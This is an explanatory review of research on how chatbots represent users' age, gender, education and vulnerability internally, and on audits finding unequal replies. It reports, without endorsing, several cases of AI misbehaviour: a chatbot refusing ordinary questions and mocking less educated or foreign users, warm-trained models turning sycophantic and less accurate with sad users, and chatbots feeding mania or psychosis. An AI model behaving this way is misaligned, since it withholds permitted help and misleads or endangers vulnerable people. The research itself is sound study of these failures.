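# Internal representations of user attributes and vulnerability in conversational models

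## What is a chatbot's internal model of its user?

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its replies depend partly on clues about the user. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* with one question spelled two ways. A user who asks "What color is a football?" probably writes American English, so "brown" is a fitting reply. A user who asks "What colour is a football?" probably means the game Americans call soccer, so the reply should describe a black and white ball. Neither user has mentioned a country, so a reply that ignored the spelling would have to cover both balls.

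Researchers call this implicit personalization, which means that a chatbot's replies change in response to cues about a user who has stated no attributes. A cue is anything in the conversation that is evidence about the user, such as slang, typing errors or choice of topic. The football case is harmless, but the same process could give people with little schooling worse answers than others get. To find out whether it does, researchers have begun to look inside the models for the information that links the cue to the reply.

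There are two reasons to expect a chatbot to represent information about its user. Language models first learn from text by many authors, and *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a research proposal, points out that inferring an author's preferences helps in modelling what that author writes. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its replies. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this training favours models that tailor a reply to whoever is rating it.

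### Reading and altering activations

While a language model processes a conversation, it computes lists of numbers called activations. It does this in a series of stages, called layers, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Activations vary with the conversation, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed in training and are the same for every user. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Researchers can record activations only by running the model on their own machines, which requires the developer to have published the parameters. Nearly all research on the subject therefore uses these open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are less capable than the leading commercial systems.

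The residual stream is a vector, or list of numbers, at each word position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the word's initial encoding and the output of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. If an early layer detects a British spelling, a much later layer can still use that fact. Components called attention heads copy information between word positions, so a cue in the first message can reach the place where the reply begins. The stream can hold many pieces of information at once because each can have its own direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the thousands of numbers.

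A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops later versions of it for Google's commercial models. To build a probe, researchers collect conversations by users whose attribute they know, run them through the model, and record the residual stream at one layer, either at the last word or as an average over all positions. They then fit one weight to each recorded number so that the weighted sum is high for one group of users and low for the other. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. Researchers test the probe by measuring its accuracy on conversations not used in the fitting.

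Suppose, for illustration, that the residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands, and that a probe for university education had the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8). A conversation produces the activations (2, −1, 1). The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results:

0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability. Here it gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so the probe estimates an 88% chance that the user went to university. A score of 0 would mean 50%, and a score of −2 would mean 12%. Real probes usually add a constant to the sum. For an attribute with several values, such as age group, they compute one score per value and scale the results so the probabilities add up to one.

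*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, also cautions that it is far from obvious what one can infer from a successful probe. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the reply changes.

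One way to interfere is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations during generation to change what the model represents. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the usual method. Researchers average the activations over texts that show an attribute and subtract the average over texts that show its opposite. They add the resulting vector v to the activations x at a chosen strength α, so that x becomes x + αv. In the example above, using the probe's weights as v and −4 as α turns (2, −1, 1) into (−0.4, −1, −2.2), and the estimated chance of a university education drops from 88% to 12%. The user's words are unchanged, so any systematic change in the reply comes from the edit.

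If adding a steering vector for education changes a model's output, the change may not be due to education. The vector may also encode something that tends to accompany education, such as a formal tone, and adding any large enough vector will change the output. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare their steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, and also check how much the model's answers about other attributes change.

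Ablation removes one direction from the activations to see what the model does without it. In the example, the activations extend 2 units along the probe's direction. Subtracting that part leaves (0.8, −1, −0.6), which has a score of 0, so the probe can do no better than chance. If the replies then change, the model was relying on something that lay in that direction. If they stay the same, the model may still be using information about education, because the second number, to which the probe gave no weight, is still −1 and may carry some of that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that projecting out what a probe uses leaves intact whatever the model encodes at right angles to it.

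### What counts as a user model

As a working definition, a user model is the information in a language model's activations about the person it is talking to, insofar as that information shapes its replies. The language model is the whole system, and the user model is something inside it. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues look for the user model in the form of linear directions in the residual stream, one for each attribute. Their group was also the first to show users such a model on a screen.

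Choi and colleagues set two conditions, consistency and control, for claiming to have found a chatbot's internal model of its user. Consistency requires that what the researcher reads from the activations match the assumptions visible in the chatbot's later replies. Control requires that editing the representation change those replies accordingly. For example, an edit from female to male should change advice on formal wear from women's clothes to men's. Holmov and colleagues similarly require a user state to be both readable and writable. Passing both tests does not single out one representation as the true one, and Choi and colleagues doubt that a "true" one is even well defined. They settle for predicting behaviour across many different edits.

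A user model in this sense can form within a single conversation, without any written record. It differs from the profile that some chatbots keep through a memory feature, which is a condensed description of the user that the chatbot receives as part of its input. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* discusses profiles of this kind.

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish who the user is, what an observer can predict from the activations, and what the model acts on. A slightly extended example from Choi and colleagues shows how these can differ. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the chatbot quotes the rate for the euro, as it would for someone from France. Suppose the user is in fact a Brazilian planning a holiday. The model has then acted as if the user were from France. A probe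 might predict either country. The activations could retain traces of Portuguese phrasing, from which a probe with enough labelled examples would correctly predict Brazil, although nothing in the reply depended on those traces. The probe would then be wrong about the chatbot's user model, in which the user is from France.

For this reason, Choi and colleagues judge a reading of the activations against the model's "revealed belief", which is what it assumes about the user, rightly or wrongly, when it answers follow-up questions. For example, they might append the question "Where can I renew my driver's license?" to a conversation. If the answer names a renewal centre in Tokyo, the model has assumed the user is in Japan. Because models also fall back on defaults, the researchers compare this answer with the model's answer to the same question without any information about the user.

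Holmov and colleagues test this more directly by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their income level. They rotate the order of the options so that a preference for option A does not distort the result. This gives a probability for each of a fixed set of values. However, the method is further from ordinary use, because the assumption a model makes when asked about a user may differ from the one it uses when giving that user travel advice.

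Philosophers have set similar conditions for representation in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. Two of them are that the system uses the information for the task at hand and that the representation can be wrong, because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. The 2025 paper leaves misrepresentation off its own list, but there is a practical reason for considering it in user models, since a mistaken estimate of a user could lead to a bad reply.

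### Two senses of vulnerability

The word "vulnerable" covers two situations. Some users tend to get worse replies because of their background, and others are in a state in which a given reply is more likely to hurt them. Public health research has separate terms for the two. In a model by Finn Diderichsen, which *Who is worthy of protection?* revisits, health inequality arises from the interplay of unequal exposure and unequal vulnerability. *School-related mediators in social inequalities in smoking* uses a version of the same framework. It defines differential exposure as people in different social positions having different chances of meeting a hazard, and differential susceptibility as the same hazard having a different effect depending on what else is acting on a person. *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* replaces the word "vulnerability" with exposure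 and susceptibility, arguing that neither alone fully explains health inequities.

With chatbots, the hazard is a bad reply. A person who writes halting English is more exposed if they get a vaguer answer about a medicine than a fluent writer would. If two people receive the same competent weight-loss plan and one has an eating disorder, that person is more susceptible. Circumstances that aren't psychological can matter too. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbot replies to young people, one expert notes that suggesting abortion may be appropriate in one social setting but dangerous where abortion is illegal. *Beyond Her* (2026), on role-play companion chatbots, urges developers to stop treating risk as the same for all users.

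The same person can be vulnerable in both ways, but a user model plays a different part in each. When people get worse replies because of their background, a user model may be the cause, and the remedy would be to stop it from influencing the answer. When a reply is dangerous because of the user's state, the problem may be that the chatbot formed no estimate of that state, or formed one and did not act on it. Answering everyone identically would prevent the first kind of harm but not the second.

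### From cue to harm

A user model explains unequal harm only if a cue changes an internal state of the chatbot, that state changes the reply, and the reply causes the harm.

cue → internal state → reply → harm

The main rival explanation is that the reply depends on how the model understood the request, not on what it inferred about the user. Jin and colleagues draw a causal graph in which two paths lead from the user's text to the reply, one through what the text asks and one through the background the model infers. A question full of typing errors might get a poor answer because the model took its author to be uneducated, or because it misread the question. An observer who sees only the reply can't tell which happened. To hold meaning constant, Jin and colleagues rewrite a question in the style of another group and compare the replies. This method can establish that a cue changes the reply,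 but it doesn't examine the model's internal state.

To show that a cue changes a model's internal state, researchers need to vary the cue, keep the request fixed and measure the activations. The measurement also has to pick up more than the cue's own words. Activations encode the text, so a probe for age may only detect vocabulary or topics common among older people. Its accuracy should therefore be compared with the text floor, which is how well an attribute can be predicted from surface wording alone, without the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) concludes that a real test needs data in which the wording does not give the attribute away. A reader would have to infer the attribute from the meaning of the text, because word counts would not reveal it. For example, a user who remembers watching the first Moon landing on television the summer before starting school has revealed their age to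 within a year or two without using any words typical of that age.

Showing that the state changes the reply requires steering or ablating the state while keeping the conversation the same. Random vectors of equal length and vectors for unrelated attributes serve as controls, and the text has to remain coherent. Researchers choose how strongly to steer, and strong steering may show what the state can do to a reply without showing what it does in an ordinary conversation. In a stricter test, researchers leave the cue in place, block the internal change it normally produces, and check whether the difference between the replies shrinks. The share that disappears estimates mediation, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate state.

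The claim that the reply does the harm is about people, so measuring activations cannot settle it. Jin and colleagues stress that implicit personalization is neither good nor bad in itself. They consider the football answer a benefit to the user, lower-quality help for users from poorer backgrounds a wrong, and agreement with a user's misinformation pleasant for the user but bad for society. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a personalized reply is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

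The evidence required also depends on what "vulnerability" means. Evaluators can test whether one group gets worse replies than another by scoring both groups' replies against a single standard, such as factual accuracy. They can't use this method to detect replies that endanger someone in a particular state, because the same words may be safe for another person. For that, they have to take the user's circumstances into account, either by asking experts who understand those circumstances or by using evidence of what happened to the user afterwards.

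## Do chatbots serve vulnerable users worse?

In a behavioural audit, researchers vary the information a chatbot receives about a user, or the way the user writes, and score the replies without looking inside the model. These audits have repeatedly found that some users get worse replies than others. The size of the gap depends on the model and on whether the researchers described a user in words, simulated one or used real people's conversations.

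### Education, English and country of origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. They placed a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and compared the answers with those each model gave without a biography.

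On TruthfulQA, Claude, Llama and GPT-4 were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The pattern was weaker on the science questions. Claude's accuracy fell for less educated users, but Llama's fell only for those who were also non-native speakers (and then only at p < 0.1), and GPT-4's small declines were not statistically significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

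Country of origin mattered less on its own. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama performed essentially the same for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude did worse for the Iranians, but it did better for the American man and both Chinese users than with no biography. When the biographies described people with little education, accuracy dropped for all three countries, except for GPT-4 and Llama on TruthfulQA.

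Claude declined to answer 3.61% of questions without a biography and almost 11% when the biography described a foreigner with little education, while the rates for GPT-4 and Llama stayed below 2% in both conditions. The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, against less than 1% for highly educated ones. In one case Claude declined a technical question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power, female health and the September 11 attacks. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users.

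Every user asked the same question, so these results more likely reflect the model's reaction to the person than a misread request. However, the biographies stated the user's background outright, so the experiment shows how a model responds to a description rather than how it personalizes implicitly. A language model wrote most of the biographies used to compare education and English proficiency. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such texts tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the effect. They also acknowledge that few people introduce themselves this way, and suggest that a chatbot's memory feature is the closest everyday equivalent.

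The researchers did not examine the models' activations, but they guess that training is the cause. Human raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training might also teach it to withhold an answer when it predicts that the answer would mislead the user. Both explanations require the model to form some estimate of the user.

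### What later models show

Those three models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the version of the study that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings still covers only three. Later studies show that replies still vary with the user's apparent background, but because they use different designs, they can't show whether the original gaps have narrowed.

In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models explained mathematics and science problems to students whose profiles gave their income, school and other attributes. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families than to those from low-income families, in both Indian and American settings. Most of the models also gave simpler explanations to students with disabilities. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.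 A simpler explanation isn't always worse, and a struggling student may prefer it, but family income is a poor indicator of how well a particular student understands algebra.

The largest test of later models, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), concerns English fluency. It started with writing requests that real users had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of proficiency in five respects, including vocabulary, organization and grammar. Then 34 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, answered 5,000 of these requests, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

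Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If the relationship is linear, going from the bottom to the top of the scale on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. This is a modest gap for a single weakness, but a person who writes poor English usually has several. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but they did copy the weaker vocabulary and organization, which is unhelpful for people who use a chatbot because they want better English than their own.

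It is less clear that the models were reacting to the writer. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some requests had probably lost information. One of the five aspects was content, or how relevant and well developed the ideas were, and a poorly developed request gives any reader less information. Zhou and colleagues gave the rating model a good translation of each request so that it judged every reply against what the user had wanted. This makes the measured loss to the user more credible, but it doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the request or gave a worse reply because the writer was less fluent.

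There is also evidence that newer models still respond to who the user appears to be. *user awareness in frontier models*, a forum post comparing 24 models, reports that all six model families gave lower confidence and grades when the user appeared to be a particular named person, and that newer versions did not consistently show smaller shifts. The comparison did not concern a vulnerable group, so it supports only the general point that a user's apparent identity affects responses.

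### Advice that shifts with the conversation

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real people's own writing instead of biographies or machine translations. The researchers took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with various chatbots, added an identical question to the end of each, and recorded how Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) answered it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The salary questions required a figure, and all the others had yes-or-no answers. The researchers wrote the questions so that the answers should not depend on the user's identity.

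Even so, in some of the five areas, more than half of the questions received significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for a benefit, although eligibility did not depend on gender.

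These figures can make the harm seem greater than it is. The share of questions affected measures how often a difference is detectable, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference is detectable. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show. The salary differences are easier to interpret. The largest was just over $400, which Kearney and colleagues describe as relatively small.

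The differences also did not always disadvantage the groups one might expect. Both models were more likely to recommend medical attention to most non-White groups than to White users, and Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The researchers measured whether answers were consistent but did not score their correctness, so the results are stronger evidence of unequal treatment than of worse treatment.

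The paper's title attributes the shifts to the way people talk, but the conversations also differed in subject. Many participants had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial topic, and some may have mentioned their age or ethnicity. An older person who had just defended conservative opinions might get a more conservative answer about climate change because of those opinions, whatever the model inferred about their age. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but did not separate style from content. They also note that the final question often changed the subject abruptly, so the results may differ in ordinary use.

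### Users in distress

A person's state, like their background, can affect the accuracy of the answers they get. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to sound warmer. The training used replies from real conversations, which the researchers had rewritten in a more empathetic style while keeping the content as close as they could. They then compared each model with its original version on factual and medical questions with verifiable answers.

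On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. The gap was also wider when the user offered a wrong answer, which suggests the warm models were more reluctant to contradict people.

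To check whether training itself had caused the drop in performance, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm, without further training, produced smaller and less consistent losses. The researchers wrote the sad users' sentences themselves, and no one was harmed by a wrong answer. But adding one sentence to a fixed question isolates that sentence's effect, and the result is troubling for companies that market warm chatbots to lonely people.

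Accuracy scores can't be used to identify replies that are dangerous only to people in a particular state. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, an audit built to find such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, playing down symptoms or becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

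The resulting 30 kinds of user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the chatbot's conduct in each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The effect of the user's aim depended on the vulnerability. Chatbots generally showed little concerning behaviour towards users with OCD, but showed more when these users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions. According to the instructions in the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, risky actions for OCD meant making checking or cleaning rituals more efficient. Advice on doing a task efficiently would be useful in most other conversations.

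The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Their preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives the example of a user with mania who describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot responds with enthusiasm, and the user feels validated, takes on more, and sleeps even less. Each reply might look friendly and encouraging to a reader who did not know about the mania.

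Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok-4 had the highest. Because Claude models had played the users and scored the conversations, the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the first audit. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the ranking is less informative than the finding that a chatbot's weak points depend on the user.

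The automated scores agree with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange. Neither correlation is high, and clinicians often disagree about how concerning a single reply is.

As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. But the researchers instructed these users to keep to everyday matters, such as putting off a difficult email or thinking about quitting a job, so the conversations differed as well as the users. The comparison therefore shows that chatbots behave worse in conversations about mental illness, but not that a chatbot would answer the same message differently depending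 on what it inferred about the sender.

The simulated users were also told to provoke a failure, so the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use.

### How an average hides a group

Developers often summarize a chatbot's performance in one figure, which can conceal failures of this kind. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users get bad replies 30% of the time, and the other 95% get them 4% of the time. The overall rate is

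0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 4% = 1.5% + 3.8% = 5.3%

A second chatbot that gives everyone bad replies 5.3% of the time has the same average. If each chatbot replied once to each of 1,000 users, both would produce 53 bad replies, but the first would give 15 of them to a group of 50 people.

The overall rate can fall even when the chatbot gets worse for the small group. If an update cut the majority's rate from 4% to 3% but raised the small group's from 30% to 40%, the overall rate would fall from 5.3% to 4.85%, and the developer would have reason to think the update had made the chatbot safer.

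The warmth experiment shows that general tests can miss specific failures. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave their models two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematical reasoning. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama model, which did worse on the knowledge test. A developer relying on those scores would not have learned that the models had become less accurate with sad users, because the tests include no sad users.

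An audit can find a disparity without looking inside the model by reporting results separately for each group, as the audits described here did. This works if the auditors know which groups to compare and test enough people in each. In a sample of 100 users, the small group in the example would have about five members. There would be a 17% chance that none of the five got a bad reply, in which case the auditors would miss the disparity.

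Intersecting groups make this harder. Imagine that 10% of users have little schooling, 10% are non-native speakers, and 2% are both. Suppose the chatbot fails that 2% of users 30% of the time and everybody else 4% of the time. An auditor who looked only at schooling would find a failure rate of 9.2% among people with little of it, since a fifth of them are also non-native speakers:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%

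An auditor who looked only at language would get the same figure. Each auditor would conclude that their group had a moderate disadvantage, although most of its members had none and a few had a severe one. Finding those few requires testing users who have the combination of attributes, and they make up only 20 of every 1,000 users.

The published results suggest that combinations of user characteristics matter. In the biography experiment, country of origin made little difference for highly educated users but much more for those with little education. In SIM-VAIL, the most concerning replies came from particular pairings of illness and user aim, which a tester would have missed by varying only one of the two. Kearney and colleagues did not test combinations of identities and list this as future work.

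### Harm that builds over time

An average over replies can also hide what happens as a conversation goes on. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, argues that evaluators should judge the course of a conversation instead of its end point. It also warns that fixed sets of test questions lose their value once developers use them in training.

The best evidence from real users comes from *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation. Some came from 110 study participants who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The rest were donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it expressed, if any, and each reply by its approach, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question. The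 researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to respond in each way.

GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika mostly asked them questions. When a user expressed distress that had no outside trigger, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week over the four weeks, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Replies that set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere became more common, and an audit of only the first week would have missed both changes.

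GPT-4.1 may have asked fewer questions because it kept a memory of earlier sessions in this study and already had information about users' circumstances, in which case the drop would not indicate worse service. The researchers found no change in how often users expressed each kind of vulnerability, but they could not rule out that users described their distress differently over the weeks.

Chu and colleagues also compared users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask high-scoring users a follow-up question than to ask others. Replika, by contrast, asked high-scoring users more follow-up questions when their distress had no outside trigger. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and neither result remained statistically significant after their strictest correction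 for multiple testing. High-scoring users may also write different messages, so the comparisons can't show that the chatbots had recognized their condition.

Clinicians have found a similar withdrawal within a single conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing a new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The participants then judged 829 of the model's replies against guidelines adapted from clinical practice.

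Nearly all the replies expressed empathy, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a client who disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% on the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance on the first. However, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk openly as the client disclosed more.

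Every message added a risk factor, so the client's situation became more serious as the conversation grew longer. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model stopped asking questions because the client was at high risk or because the conversation was long. Judd and colleagues chose an open model partly so that others could look for the cause in its activations.

SIM-VAIL found that concerning behaviour generally increased from turn to turn, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Some of this increase must come from the method, because the simulated user kept pressing for a failure and could end the conversation after getting one. But Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4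 points lower than in a matching conversation that kept the original reply.

A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. A transcript would not show whether the model had changed its estimate of the user during the conversation or had simply continued in the manner it had already adopted.

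## Can a user's age, gender, education and income be read from a model's activations?

Simple probes can identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status almost without error when language models play the users, but they do much worse on real people's conversations. The results also depend on whether researchers train a probe to predict the user's actual attributes or the ones the model infers, since the two often differ.

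Research began with models that could not hold a conversation. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) studied versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which turn text into vectors for other programs to use. They averaged each model's activations over a product review or social media post, then trained a small neural network to predict the writer's gender or, for the reviews, whether the writer was under 35 or over 45.

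Lauscher and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a probe misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. For gender, the larger RoBERTa model scored about 81 on Facebook posts by public figures. Scores on posts by members of the US Congress were only around 57, which they attributed to the more formal setting. Scores were higher for models trained on more text and had not levelled off at 30 billion words. In most of the models, the later layers carried the most information about the author.

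### Probes trained on role-played users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied the method to Meta's chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. They needed conversations by users with known attributes to fit their probes, so they had language models role-play such users. They collected 13,900 conversations covering age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

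Chen and colleagues used coarse categories in the data for their later study. They divided socioeconomic status into lower, middle and upper, and education into some education, high school, and college or beyond. They initially included non-binary users but ran into numerous problems and kept only two genders, so a probe trained on these data can only classify users as male or female.

After each conversation, the researchers appended the beginning of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the residual stream at the final word. To continue the sentence, the model needs whatever the conversation has revealed about age, so this is a natural place to look for it. At each layer they fitted logistic probes of the form

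p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

This is the same calculation as in the earlier three-number example, except that the residual stream x and the fitted weights θ each contain 5,120 numbers. The result, p(x), is the estimated probability that the user has a particular attribute value, such as being an adolescent.

On conversations not used to fit them, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.97 for socioeconomic status, 0.96 for education and 0.94 for gender. Random guessing would be right half the time for gender and a third of the time for socioeconomic status. A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's message, without the appended sentence, and still reached 0.91 to 0.96, so the information was present even when nothing had prompted the model to describe its user. Chen and colleagues used this second set for their steering experiments.

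The probes' accuracy rose from the early layers to the later ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes were detecting more than wording. Early layers mostly encode individual words and their immediate context, while later layers encode more information derived from them. A probe that detected only vocabulary should therefore be about as accurate at early layers as at late ones.

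This argument is weaker than it looks because the appended sentence always ends with the same word. Before the first layer, the vector at that position is identical in every conversation, so a probe there can do no better than guessing. Accuracy has to rise as attention heads bring in information from the conversation, even if that information is only which words it contains. *How High Is 0.6?* gives a more direct reason for doubt, reporting that wording alone predicts all four attributes almost as well as the probes do.

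The basic finding holds in more than one model. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues found linear directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. A forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, reports high accuracy in distinguishing four age groups from the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, a much smaller model. When a user of a different age took over the conversation unannounced, the predicted age typically changed to match the new user in about one turn.

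### Real users reveal less

Probes trained on role-played users might have learned only how a language model imagines people, such as an older person. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on Reddit posts, where accuracy was 85%. Later, 19 people chatted with the model in a study of the researchers' dashboard, which shows users the probes' readings. After six turns of conversation, the readings were correct 78% of the time.

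They were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns, when the model had less information. With so few participants, the gap could be partly due to chance. If it is real and the chatbot acts on these estimates, women would more often get replies suited to someone else.

The largest test on real conversations had less favourable results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections in which participants had reported their own attributes. One was PRISM, the 8,011 conversations that Kearney and colleagues used in their audit of advice. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 English conversations by people in India and the United States. The researchers trained probes on the last token's activations at every layer of Llama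 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, except that no layer of Gemma gave a useful reading of education on PRISM. But the probes' macro F1 scores were low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the groups, so small groups count as much as large ones. The best scores were around 40 when the probe had to choose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50.

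Weak probes don't seem to fully explain the low scores. Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model, and asked it to choose the user's attributes from a list. Its score for education was 33.0, no better than random guessing. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, and it tended to label users as male, young and native speakers of English. Many of the conversations probably contain little evidence of these attributes. A language model told to play an older adult is likely to mention retirement, but a real 70-year-old who asks for a recipe may write nothing that reveals her age.

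English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, both for the probes and for Kimi. Audits have found that models give worse answers to people who are not fluent in English, so at least one disadvantaged group is partly recognizable from ordinary conversation. Neither collection records income, so predicting income from activations is largely untested on real users. The 0.97 figure for socioeconomic status comes entirely from role-played users.

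### The user's attributes or the model's assumption

All these studies scored a reading as correct if it matched the user's actual attributes, or those of the role the user was playing. Choi and colleagues instead scored a reading against the belief the model revealed in its answers to follow-up questions.

A probe trained on users' true attributes can give a different result from one trained on the model's revealed beliefs about them. In one PRISM conversation, a man asks how to earn extra money to pay off his credit card debt, and then how to stop spending when he lacks the willpower. Suppose a chatbot given these messages is asked for a short biography of the user and writes about a woman. The first probe should output "male" and the second "female". If the man then asks what to wear to a job interview and the chatbot suggests a blouse, only the second probe's output helps to explain the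 suggestion.

The choice also affects what an accuracy figure means. If a chatbot assumes the right gender in 65% of conversations, a probe that reads those assumptions perfectly would score only 65% against users' true genders, and might look inaccurate. A classifier that identified every user's true gender would score 100% but would be wrong about the chatbot's assumption in 35% of conversations.

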